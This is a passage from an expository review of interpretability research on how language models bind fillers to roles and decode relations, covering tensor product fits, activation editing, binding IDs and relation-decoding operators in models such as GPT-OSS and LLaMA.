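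That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The filler vectors had 100 entries for the 96 different nouns and verbs in the simple sentences, and 300 entries for the 300 nouns in the lists, so the formula could assign every word an unrelated vector in each role. These fits show the additive part of the claim, that a sum of pair vectors preserves the information the decoder uses.

The longer sentences allow a comparison between linear roles, which are based on word order, and grammatical roles. A grammatical role here is a path through the sentence's parse tree, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". Linear roles did substantially better in all seven models. One possible reason is that the decoders had to output the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to output a parse instead. Linear roles still did best. The activation at the full stop seems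 to encode mainly word order, from which the new decoders apparently learned to infer the grammar. Other tokens may hold more grammatical information, as the experiments on GPT-OSS below suggest.

### When the approximation works better than the original

For the longer sentences, the decoders were often more accurate on the formula's approximations than on the real activations they had been trained on. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, accuracy was 0.96 on the approximations and 0.71 on the real activations.

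McCoy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the activations have an approximate symbolic structure. The decoder learns to rely on that structure, and the formula provides a cleaner version of it. They connect this to *limitivism*, Smolensky's view that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only realize them approximately.

A simple example shows how a cleaner version could arise. Suppose the reading along one direction is +1 when "spy" is the subject and −1 when "poet" is, and the rest of the sentence adds anything from −1.5 to 1.5. The decoder learns that a positive reading means "spy", but for some sentences about spies the reading is −0.5, so it outputs "poet". The formula is a least-squares fit over many thousands of sentences, so the other influences largely average out and its reading for "spy" is close to +1. The formula also receives the correct words and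 positions as input, so it keeps a word even if the language model failed to store it.

The result is good evidence that the decoder relies on the additive part of the activation. The remainder may not be an imperfection, though. GPT-OSS uses the activation at the full stop to predict what comes next, and the part that interferes with reconstructing the sentence may help with that prediction. McCoy and colleagues accept that such deviations may give networks abilities that a purely symbolic system lacks. The improvement also doesn't show whether the pair vectors factor into fillers and roles, because averaging would work just as well on a table of unrelated pair vectors.

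### Replacing GPT-OSS's representation of its input

The full-stop experiments have another limitation. They show what a newly trained decoder can use, but the language model itself may not use the same information. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced activations inside GPT-OSS and let the model produce its own answer. They used six tasks:

| Task | Example | Linear roles | Task roles |
|---|---|---|---|
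| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 | 94 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters, all gamblers are painters, so no gamblers are agents | 1,956 | 1,772 |
| Code execution | Put "Q" in front of S, M, V | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Passive | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" | 993 | 1,130 |
| Present tense | "The spies helped the poet" becomes "The spies help the poet" | 993 | 1,130 |
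| Question | "The spy would help the poet" becomes "Would the spy help the poet?" | 1,038 | 1,283 |

The last two columns give the number of roles in the two strongest schemes. Both assume that the activation at each token represents that token and all the earlier ones. The linear scheme identifies each word by its position in the sequence so far. In the task scheme, a role combines the word's place in the task's structure with the place of the token whose activation represents it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, "spy" has the role "subject, relative to the verb" at "helped" and "subject, relative to the object" at "poet". The scheme includes both places because a word may affect some later words more than others. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" should matter more to the activation at "poet" than to the one at "spy".

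The researchers fitted a separate formula for each of the model's 25 layers. At test time, they used the formulas to supply every activation for the part of the prompt that varied and for the formatting tokens after it. They kept the model's own activations for the fixed instructions and worked examples. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the combined activations.

On its own, GPT-OSS scored 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the other tasks. With the task roles, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of these scores on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. No other role scheme did as well on any task, although linear roles came close on the three language tasks. Having more roles does not by itself explain the advantage, since the task scheme has fewer roles than the linear one for syllogisms. In code execution, a simpler scheme with 99 task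 roles and one word per activation slightly outperformed the linear scheme with 1,329 roles.

These fits are also more constrained than the ones for simple sentences. The role vectors had only 50 entries, so more than a thousand of them cannot be linearly independent, and the formula cannot assign an arbitrary vector to every pair. But the constraint is weaker than the role counts suggest, because many roles can hold only one word, such as "the".

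The formula adds up one contribution per token, so no entry of its output can equal the product of two numbers in an arithmetic prompt. If *a* and *b* are each 1 or 2, the four products are 1, 2, 2 and 4. For any function of the form g(a) + h(b), the first and last values have the same total as the middle two, but 1 + 4 is not 2 + 2. GPT-OSS still answered the arithmetic task nearly as well as before, so it must be able to finish the multiplication at the positions where it writes its answer. The experiment therefore tests how the model stores the question, and much of the computation that produces the answer may take place elsewhere.

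### Moving an adjective

Replacing everything at once does not show whether GPT-OSS treats the parts of the formula separately. To test this, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for one word in one role and added another, then checked whether the answer changed to match. They tried 31 types of edit on 100 examples each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. Some of the results were:

| Edit | Accuracy |
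|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change a letter in a list in Python code | 0.99 |
| Change which function the code calls | 0.95 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective (present-tense task) | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase (present-tense task) | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause (present-tense task) | 0.958 |

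Most of these are above the average, so some of the other types must have done worse.

The first three edits change a filler. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The others change a role. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", which GPT-OSS has to put into the present tense. The aim is to make "polite" describe the economists without changing the prompt. Under the task scheme, every activation from "polite" onwards contains "polite" as an object adjective. In the intended sentence, "polite" would come before "economists", so the activations at the earlier words need it too. The role scheme implies these changes:

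| Activation at | Subtract | Add |
|---|---|---|
| economists | nothing | polite as subject adjective, relative to the subject |
| stopped | nothing | polite as subject adjective, relative to the verb |
| the (second) | nothing | polite as subject adjective, relative to the object's article |
| tourists | polite as object adjective, relative to the object | polite as subject adjective, relative to the object |
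| full stop | polite as object adjective, relative to the full stop | polite as subject adjective, relative to the full stop |

The activation at "polite" needs a larger change because that token's own place in the sentence changes, which changes the second part of every role it holds. The researchers made the edits in every layer. If an edit works, GPT-OSS writes "The polite economists stop the tourists".

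Some transformers add a position vector to each token at the start, and an edit like this might only alter that vector. GPT-OSS instead uses rotary position encoding, which acts on queries and keys inside the attention layers, so anything the edits change in the activations is something the model learned to put there.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the activations of the token in question. This worked almost as well as the full edit when they changed a filler, but accuracy dropped substantially when they changed a role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to take a word's identity mostly from the word's own token, while information about how the words fit together is spread over many tokens.

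Linear roles had done nearly as well as grammatical ones on the language tasks, so the edits might have worked by changing only the adjective's place in the word order. To check, the researchers compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two word positions but different grammatical positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place takes it from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same shift takes it from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits changed only word order, the vectors for one sentence would work equally well in the other.

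In all eight such comparisons, edits made for the right structure worked 94–100% of the time. Edits made for the other structure worked at most 7% of the time in five comparisons. In the other three, which all involved relative clauses, at least one mismatched edit worked 38–61% of the time. The edits clearly depend on grammatical structure, but word order seems to account for part of the effect for relative clauses.

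### Pairs missing from the fit

All of these edits used pairs already used to fit the formula, so a table of atomic pair features could have supplied the same vectors. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find such a table. They answer this objection with the test on withheld pairs, which they repeated on language models.

For the tests at the full stop, they used lists of five nouns and two-clause sentences with four noun positions, withholding ten nouns from each position. With five withheld pairs in a list, the elimination strategy would succeed once in 120 attempts. The fitted formula did far better than elimination in all seven models and at nearly every depth. The exceptions were in the first layer, where some fits did no better than the baseline. The penalty that pushes vector entries to zero was essential here.

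This is the best evidence in either study for reusable fillers. A single activation holds all the pairs, so adding word vectors to role vectors could not distinguish one word order from another. The decoder also has to put every word in the right position.

For GPT-OSS, the formula did much better than elimination on five of the six tasks when several pairs were missing. The figures below are for prompts with two withheld pairs, where elimination gives 0.5. The researchers used these prompts to choose the strength of the penalty, so the right-hand column is slightly flattering:

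| Task | Without penalty | With best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Code execution | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Passive, present tense and question | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Arithmetic is the exception. GPT-OSS may store digits in a way that does not carry over from one position to another, but the test had little chance of succeeding regardless. The researchers withheld three of the ten digits from each position (1, 2 and 3 from the first, for example), so the formula could learn each position's transformation from only seven digits. If the ten digit vectors are linearly independent, those seven do not constrain how the position transforms the other three. The language tasks have many more nouns, so a noun missing from one position is more likely to resemble a combination of nouns that appeared there. McCoy and colleagues say only that failures like this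 could come from extraneous factors such as noise.

The successes on GPT-OSS are also weaker evidence for a tensor product than those at the full stop. Each noun in the prompt has its own token, and the edits showed that GPT-OSS gets a word's identity mainly from that token. If the activation at "scientist" is roughly a scientist vector plus a position vector, a formula can predict "scientist as subject" from "scientist as object" without any product. The formula might also predict the copies of "scientist" at other tokens poorly without affecting the answer much.

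The two strongest results come from different experiments. The full-stop tests support the claim that activations holding several pairs can be factored, but they use a separately trained decoder to read those activations. The GPT-OSS edits show that the model uses the additive structure, but only for pairs that were included in the fit. A further experiment could combine these strengths by moving a word into a role from which it was withheld during fitting, then checking GPT-OSS's own answer.

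### Four methods from one fit

Zhang and McCoy reasoned that if activations are tensor product representations, methods that researchers developed separately should all follow from the same formula. They derived four of these methods from that formula and built a version of each from the fitted vectors.

For language, the researchers used sentences of the form "the doctor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the formula to three language models' activations at the full stop and to the outputs of three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search.

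**Additive analogies.** Consider this calculation on sentence vectors:

"the doctor will see the chef" − "the doctor will help the pilot" + "the lawyer will help the pilot".

The result should be close to the vector for "the lawyer will see the chef". Under the formula, subtracting the second vector from the third cancels the verb, the object and the constant b, leaving W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject), which is the same for every verb and object. The researchers computed this difference directly from the fit and added it to the first vector. This method needs one run of the model instead of three, and it found the right sentence at least as often as the usual calculation in all the models. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, the real differences for analogous sentence pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other, and the fitted differences had a similarity of 0.94 with the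 real ones.

**Linear probes.** A probe for the subject has to identify the subject from the activation *h*. Zhang and McCoy build one in three steps: undo the map W, unbind the subject role, and compare the result with every filler vector. Each step is linear, so together they form one linear probe with the scores

F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺(h − b),

where W⁺ approximately inverts W, u is the unbinding vector for the subject, I is the identity matrix and the rows of F are the filler vectors. For ModernBERT, these constructed probes identified the subject 89.6% of the time, the verb 98.0% and the object 91.5%. Ordinary trained probes scored 99.3%, 100% and 96.5%. For the other two embedding models, the constructed probes scored at least 98.3% for every role.

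The constructed probes also had similar weaknesses to the trained ones. In the GRU that reversed lists, the trained probe for the first item scored 58.7% and the constructed one 57.3%. Inverting W is the least secure step. In the list networks, W compresses 4,096 numbers into as few as 256, so it has no exact inverse. The researchers used a regularized inverse, tuned on activations whose contents they knew, and say they have no principled explanation of why it works so well.

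**Sparse autoencoders.** The same calculation can give one score for each filler in each role, such as "doctor as subject", and those scores can serve as the entries of a dictionary. The table compares these constructed dictionaries with ordinary sparse autoencoders. R² is the share of the variance explained. Quality is the probability that an atom is more active on a sentence that contains its concept than on one that does not:

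| Model | Formula R² | Trained dictionary R² | Constructed dictionary R² | Trained quality | Constructed quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 80.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
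| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

The quality comparison favours the constructed dictionaries, because the researchers specify which concepts they represent. A fairer comparison is with autoencoders trained on the same concept labels, which scored between 97.3% and 100.0%. The constructed dictionaries matched these closely except in Qwen3-8B, where they scored 94.9% against 99.8%. It is also unclear how sparse they are, because the score for an absent word is roughly the dot product of its filler vector with that of the word present, and nothing in the derivation makes this product zero.

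**Activation patching.** The prompts had the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Ordinary patching uses one activation from each of two prompts, which here had different subjects. Zhang and McCoy needed only one activation and calculated the other by adding the fitted difference between the subjects to it. The effects matched those of ordinary patching at almost every layer and token, with correlations above 0.999 and average errors of 0.0005 to 0.0014.

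### A regression with 159 vectors

The derivations are correct, but three of them follow from additivity alone. If v(doctor, subject) is the vector that represents "doctor as subject", wherever it comes from, the analogy still works because the difference is v(lawyer, subject) − v(doctor, subject) in every sentence. Patching uses the same difference. A dictionary with one atom per pair is the atomic account itself. Linear probes also require the pair vectors to be distinct enough for a linear map to separate them, but the vectors do not need to share any fillers.

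The fits are also consistent with both accounts. The vectors in the patching experiment had enough entries for W to produce any set of pair vectors, and those in the other fits were at least as long. The formula thus becomes an ordinary regression that estimates 159 vectors, one for each of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. The near-perfect match with patching is therefore strong evidence that changing the subject adds a nearly constant vector at each layer, but it is not evidence that the vectors for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" are related.

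Zhang and McCoy note that the constructed probes reuse the same filler vectors for every role, and suggest that different probes may share components. In a lookup table, though, the filler vectors only label the columns of W, so reusing them would work equally well if the columns had nothing in common.

The regression also shows that the additive account leaves out 26–36% of the variance at the full stop in the three language models. Every sentence has the same template, so the subject, verb and object together determine the activation. Apart from rounding and imperfect training, whatever the formula misses must therefore depend on *combinations* of words, such as the doctor and the chef together, which a sum with one term per word cannot capture. The constructed dictionaries reach an R² of 0.98 or more on the same activations only because they take the activation itself as input and can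 adjust the strength of each atom, whereas the formula uses only the three words.

Like McCoy's group, Zhang and McCoy answer the objection about lookup tables by withholding some pairs of noun and role. They refitted the formula to the embedding models without seven of the nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The average R² was 0.951 on sentences with a withheld pair and 0.973 on other new sentences. About 95% of the sentences with a withheld pair had only one, but if the formula had no information about a sentence's subject or object, R² would probably fall by far more than 0.02. The vectors for a noun in the two roles must therefore be related.

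They may, however, be related in an uninteresting way. An embedding model for search could represent a sentence mostly as a collection of words, with a small adjustment for who did what to whom. A formula that reused the object vector for the subject would then have a high R². The probes show that these models distinguish subjects from objects, but not how much of the variance the distinction accounts for. The full-stop test avoids this problem by requiring the correct order. Zhang and McCoy did not run the withheld test on the language models or on the patching fits, where it would have been most useful.

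### Templates and chosen roles

Both studies use sentences from templates or small grammars, and the researchers choose the fillers and roles in advance. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks where it is fairly clear what the network must represent because they want to study how it represents that information. They note that a short program could solve all of their tasks perfectly. Most natural text is not like this, and we cannot tell from these results how much of an activation the formula would explain on a news article or a conversation. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles for recurrent networks, but nobody has yet scaled this up to large language models.

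A role scheme that fits well may also make distinctions that the network does not. For example, a scheme based on position from both ends can reproduce one based only on position from the left by giving the same vector to every role with the same left-hand position. The GPT-OSS fits used one list of roles for all 25 layers, although different layers probably store different information. McCoy and colleagues could in principle have removed roles until accuracy fell, but they did not, because they wanted to show that *some* tensor product representation fits, not to identify the simplest one.

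They argue that success is meaningful because the formula is restrictive. In their example, the vectors for three lists determine the vector for a fourth, because Q M Z minus Q S plus V S must equal V M Z. This restriction is real, but any sum of letter-position vectors satisfies it, so it is again a test of additivity.

McCoy and colleagues also concede that the method cannot identify which binding scheme a network uses. They regard this as acceptable because their claim is about what the schemes share, which is that fillers and roles combine by multiplication and the resulting pairs combine by addition. They do not claim that the network ever calculates a tensor product, and they compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow.

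Fixed templates could also hide a different kind of binding. Wattenberg and Viégas mention schemes that use "ID" vectors, which encode information by reference. A model might, for instance, attach one arbitrary tag to the first person in a text and another to the second, then use the tags to look up facts about them. In a template like "The spy helped the poet", the first person is always the subject, so a formula based on grammatical roles would fit just as well even if the model used tags. Distinguishing the two would require texts in which the order of the people varies independently of their grammatical roles.

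## How language models bind attributes and decode relations

Language models attach tags of this kind. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. This pairing is new in each text, so the model has to represent it in its activations rather than its weights. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the connection by editing activations in LLaMA and Pythia models.

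### Matching tags

On their account, the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a *binding ID*. Alice and France carry the tag for the first pair, and Bob and Thailand carry the tag for the second. To answer a question about Bob's country, the model finds the country whose tag matches his. Their formula for the activation at country *a* in pair *k* is f(a) + b(k), a vector for the country plus a vector for the tag. The formula for names has the same form but uses different vectors.

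To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the difference between the two country tags in LLaMA-30b. They added the difference to the activation at France and subtracted it from the one at Thailand, which should swap the tags and make the model place Alice in Bangkok. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer:

| Tags swapped | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
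|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairing, as the account predicts, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The answers hardly changed when the researchers altered the position encoding to swap the two names' positions, so the tags don't simply record token positions.

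Tags carry over between tasks. In texts with three names and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for tags from the same task and 0.31 for random vectors. Guessing gives 0.33. The swaps worked better in larger models. However, one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

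An added tag explains why one fixed vector works for every country. If the model multiplied country and tag instead, the swap would have to add W(f ⊗ (r₂ − r₁)), which depends on the country f. But country vectors probably have a large part in common, and a product would turn that part into a fixed change, which averaging would find. The experiment therefore shows that an added tag is enough to determine the answer, but not whether some of the activation depends on country and tag jointly. Fitting a tensor product would not settle this either, because the formula includes added tags as a special case. If we append a 1 to both the country and tag vectors, their outer product contains every entry of each, and W can add them.

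Addition failed for "cats chase dogs" because one vector had to hold two pairs. Here each country has its own token, whose activation holds one country and one tag, so addition loses nothing. The model probably uses multiplication to retrieve the country. If the activation at the end of the question contains Bob's tag, the attention score for each country, xᵀMy, includes a term that multiplies Bob's tag by the country's tag. With a suitable M, this term is largest where the tags match. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some attention heads work this way, though they did not identify any. They did find that LLaMA-13b confused tags that were close together and reliably separated tags that were far apart, which fits such a score.

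### Order along a line

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags largely follow the order of the list. Their texts list seven boxes, each holding one object. In one example, Box Z comes first and holds coffee, and the question is what Box Z contains. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, a single direction ordered the boxes by their place in the list.

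The researchers pushed the activation at "Z" in the question along this direction in steps. For six successive steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. It repeated the map and skipped the coat, apparently because each place in the list covers a range of values and a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Adding the average difference between the first box and a later one had a similar effect. The researchers found the same kind of direction in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

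Adding filler words before the list moved every token without changing the order, and the value along the direction barely correlated with this shift. The direction also recorded the order when the text said only that the objects and boxes were scattered around. So it mainly encodes order of mention, which the model can then use for binding. The edits are still additions, but the tags are now close to numbers on a line. Dai and colleagues examined only the activations in the question, so their results do not show how the model tags the objects in the list.

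### Three routes to an answer

Order turns out to be an unreliable guide in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified two further ways in which models find an answer. Their method copies the activation at the last token of one text into the model's run on another, just before the model retrieves the answer. The receiving text might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The model's new answer shows what the copied activation contained:

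| Mechanism | Content of the copied activation | Answer in the receiving text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

The architecture makes something like the *reflexive* mechanism necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot find "Tim" by searching for a token that carries "tea". Instead, it uses "tea" to get a pointer to "Tim", then follows the pointer.

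The copied activation might already have contained the answer "pie" rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the receiving text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the usual layer, but it did when they copied the activation one layer later. The activation at the earlier layer therefore holds a pointer, which cannot retrieve an answer that is missing from the receiving text.

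In Gemma-2-2b with lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from nearby groups, so the signal for position seems to be blurred. The researchers modelled the score of each candidate answer as the sum of a bell curve around the position, a spike at the lexical match and a spike at the reflexive match. The resulting probabilities had a similarity of about 0.95 to the language model's own, where 1 means identical. A version with only an unblurred position term scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every candidate the same probability. All nine language models tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of the three mechanisms.

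This formula adds scores for answers, not vectors in an activation, so it does not show how the model combines tag and content. The lexical mechanism does constrain storage, because it requires the activation at "ale" to carry the identity of "Ann" as well. A sum of the form Ax + By, with a separate matrix for each slot, would be enough to store both. The model would again need to multiply only when it compares the name in the question with the names stored at the other tokens.

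### A grid of people and relations

A text can also state several facts about each person. In one example, Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city then has two indices, one for the person and one for the relation. Berlin is (2, 2) because it goes with the second person and the second relation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) fitted a regression that predicts both indices from the activation at the city. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions in a middle layer were enough to predict them. When the cities are plotted along the top two directions, they form a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

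The researchers then moved the activation at a city such as Berlin to 10,000 points across this plane. They asked the model a question that gives the relation only by example: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Berlin's score was highest when its activation lay in its own cell of the grid, and decreased smoothly with distance from the centre. Disturbing activations within the grid's subspace lowered accuracy sharply, but equivalent disturbances in a random subspace had little effect. Shifting the relation index of "Perm" in the question also moved the model's answer towards Jose's city in a different relation.

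If each city's position in the plane is the sum of a person vector and a relation vector, the cities form a grid. Phoenix + Berlin − Perm − Austin is then zero in the plane, so person and relation don't interact there. The model doesn't need an interaction to find the right city. If it gives each city one point for a matching person and one for a matching relation, only the correct city gets two.

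The grid is weaker evidence against a product than it looks. The regression searches for directions that linearly predict the two indices, so activations plotted along them will form a grid whenever the prediction is good. Any part of the activation that depends on a specific combination of person and relation could lie outside the plane those directions span.

Dai and colleagues also report that the subspace shifts between topics, such as cities and occupations, and that a translation vector realigns it. They define a separate translation for each cell, however, which moves every cell's average onto its counterpart and makes a better fit almost automatic. Their texts were synthetic, and in a dataset of real documents they could identify the indices only in passages that resembled the training examples. (A related line of work uses binding subspaces to build propositional probes, which read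 such pairings from activations.)

### Training data that produces tags

A model might not use tags if it can learn which words usually go together. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when tags appear. In one task, the input is a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and the correct output is "tall". They replaced one pair's average tag with the other's and measured how often the network switched to the other answer.

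This *flip rate* was 100% in a transformer the size of GPT-2 small when any token could serve as a name or an attribute. It fell to 44% when every token had a fixed kind of role during training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens. A feed-forward network without attention also reached 100%. Varied data thus mattered more than the architecture, and a network can compare tags without attention.

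A low flip rate has two possible explanations. The network may rely on the statistics of individual tokens, which is Li and Webb's interpretation, or it may multiply tag and content. Multiplication could produce tags that differ from token to token, which might lower the score because the measure looks for one vector that works for all content. Li and Webb's other task supports their interpretation, because networks with a small vocabulary, whose tokens always had the same role in training, failed when the researchers reversed those roles at test time.

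That other task also shows a limit of addition. The network sees one example of a rule, either ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens. It must then repeat the first new token under ABA or the second under ABB. When the training data were varied enough, the researchers could switch the network from one rule to the other 100% of the time by adding a vector. But applying the rule requires an interaction between the rule and the tokens, because swapping the two new tokens changes the answer in opposite directions under the two rules.

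According to Li and Webb, the transformer stores the two tokens in separate subspaces and rotates them only when the rule is ABA, which moves the correct token into the subspace that determines the output. Such a rotation multiplies the token vectors by a matrix that depends on the rule. The evidence for the rotation itself comes from plots and linear decoders, not interventions. It is unknown how the network without attention applies the rule.

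### One matrix per relation

Recalling facts learned in training poses a similar problem, with relations such as "plays the instrument" in place of the tags. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) studies how a model gets from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer. Many nonlinear layers lie between s and o, but the paper approximates all of them by Ws + b, with one matrix W and one vector b for each relation.

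They calculated W directly instead of training it, using the model's *Jacobian*, a table of derivatives showing how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They averaged the Jacobians from eight examples of a relation and scaled up the result because it underestimated the changes. They then applied the map to other subjects and checked whether it predicted the same next token as the full model.

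In GPT-J, the maps matched the model's output for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. The maps also worked in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar, the researchers inverted W to find the required change in s, made that change and let the model continue. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the forward predictions. The maps can also recover facts that the model does not state. Given prompts that repeated falsehoods such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while applying the relation's map to the subject ranked it first 54% of the time.

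The finding is that a single W works for many subjects, not that W exists, since every smooth network has a Jacobian. The approximation s + b, which treats a relation as a fixed shift, did much worse. A shift preserves every difference between two subjects, so two trumpet players from different towns would end up at different points, whereas a matrix can discard the information about their towns and keep the information about their instrument.

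For one relation, though, the matrix acts as a linear probe with many outputs. It reads one component from the subject's vector, and that vector may be an ordinary sum of directions. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that W works nearly as well without b for relations between word forms, and claims that some relations are encoded multiplicatively, not additively. "Multiplicative" here means that a matrix multiplies a vector, which is also linear and does not involve multiplying two features.

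The model has to multiply features once the relation can vary too. If the answer were a relation vector plus a subject vector, the difference between the answers for two musicians would be the same for every relation. If one plays the trumpet and the other the tuba, "trumpet" minus "tuba" would have to equal the difference between their birthplaces. The relation and the subject must therefore interact at some point in the computation, even if the model stores all its information about the subject as a sum.

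### One tensor for 47 relations

Using a separate matrix for each relation takes many parameters. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries, so one matrix has nearly 17 million parameters, and 47 of them have 788 million. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) replaces all 47 with a *tensor network* that has fewer than one million parameters. Three matrices reduce the subject, the relation and the answer to short vectors, and a small third-order tensor connects them. If these vectors have lengths 100, 8 and 100, for example, the network has about 932,000 parameters.

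Giving this network a relation's embedding produces the matrix for that relation, so its output is bilinear in relation and subject, like that of a bilinear layer. Adding a nonlinear network to process the relation first did not help.

Christ and colleagues trained new maps to predict the correct answers rather than compressing the Jacobian matrices, so the word "compression" can mislead here. Their main accuracy figures are for the dataset they trained on. For unseen subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, the average accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer. The small tensor still outperforms separately trained low-rank matrices, so the relations evidently have something in common.

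To find out what the maps extract, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait were interchangeable, reaching an accuracy of around 0.65 in any combination. Maps for countries also worked on one another's subjects. The map for a word's first letter worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", and do not represent specific relations.

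This explains how the tensor network handled relations it had not seen in training. It succeeded only when a new relation was so close to a known one that their maps were interchangeable, except on a set of arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", where accuracy on new relations was 0.96. Arithmetic relations vary in a regular way that the tensor can capture, but some of them are also the easiest to explain without a matrix. If the model represents numbers along a line, "plus 6" can be represented by adding a vector.

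### Answers inside the subject's vector

A common theory is that models store facts in their weights as a matrix-valued sum of outer products, each of which links a subject and relation to an answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which the subject's embedding contains the answers and the feed-forward layer only selects one.

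One study examined one-layer transformers that had to memorize random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each relation gave every subject a different answer from the same pool of 4,096. In the study's mathematical construction, a subject's embedding has one block per relation, which contains a code for the answer. The feed-forward layer receives the relation from the question and passes on only the matching block. ReLU units can do this because ReLU(a + g − 1) equals the product *ag* when *a*, an entry of the code, and *g*, the signal for the relation, are each 0 or 1. The embedding's length only has to grow with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects.

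Ravfogel and colleagues call this embedding a linear superposition of attribute vectors. It is also a tensor product representation, with relations as roles and answers as fillers. A single bilinear operation on the embedding and the relation's unbinding vector reads out the answer. Christ and colleagues' tensor has the same form, although their results suggest that the roles in GPT-J would be broad properties.

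Trained networks learned a similar solution. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorize 16 relations perfectly, while networks with fixed random embeddings needed 512. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from the subject's embedding to the answer's vector. These maps identified the answers almost perfectly for subjects left out of the fit.

That result is good evidence that this small network reuses answer vectors across relations. No two subjects have the same answer in a relation, so each left-out subject has an answer that was not in the data used for the fit for that relation. The test therefore withholds pairs of answer and relation, and a lookup table of unrelated pair vectors would fail it. Each embedding also holds up to 16 pairs at once, which rules out plain addition.

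Other experiments confirm that the feed-forward layer is a selector. The researchers froze it, invented new random facts and calculated embeddings to encode them. The network correctly answered a substantial share of the questions about these facts without retraining. When the researchers made the embeddings too short, with 24 to 48 dimensions for 16 relations, 78–84% of the wrong answers were correct for the same subject but a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

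The scheme needs much more storage to answer questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass. Either the embeddings must hold every chain of relations, and the number of chains grows exponentially with their length, or a feed-forward layer must store all the facts. If the network writes out the intermediate answer, it can look up the wife's embedding and repeat the simple selection.

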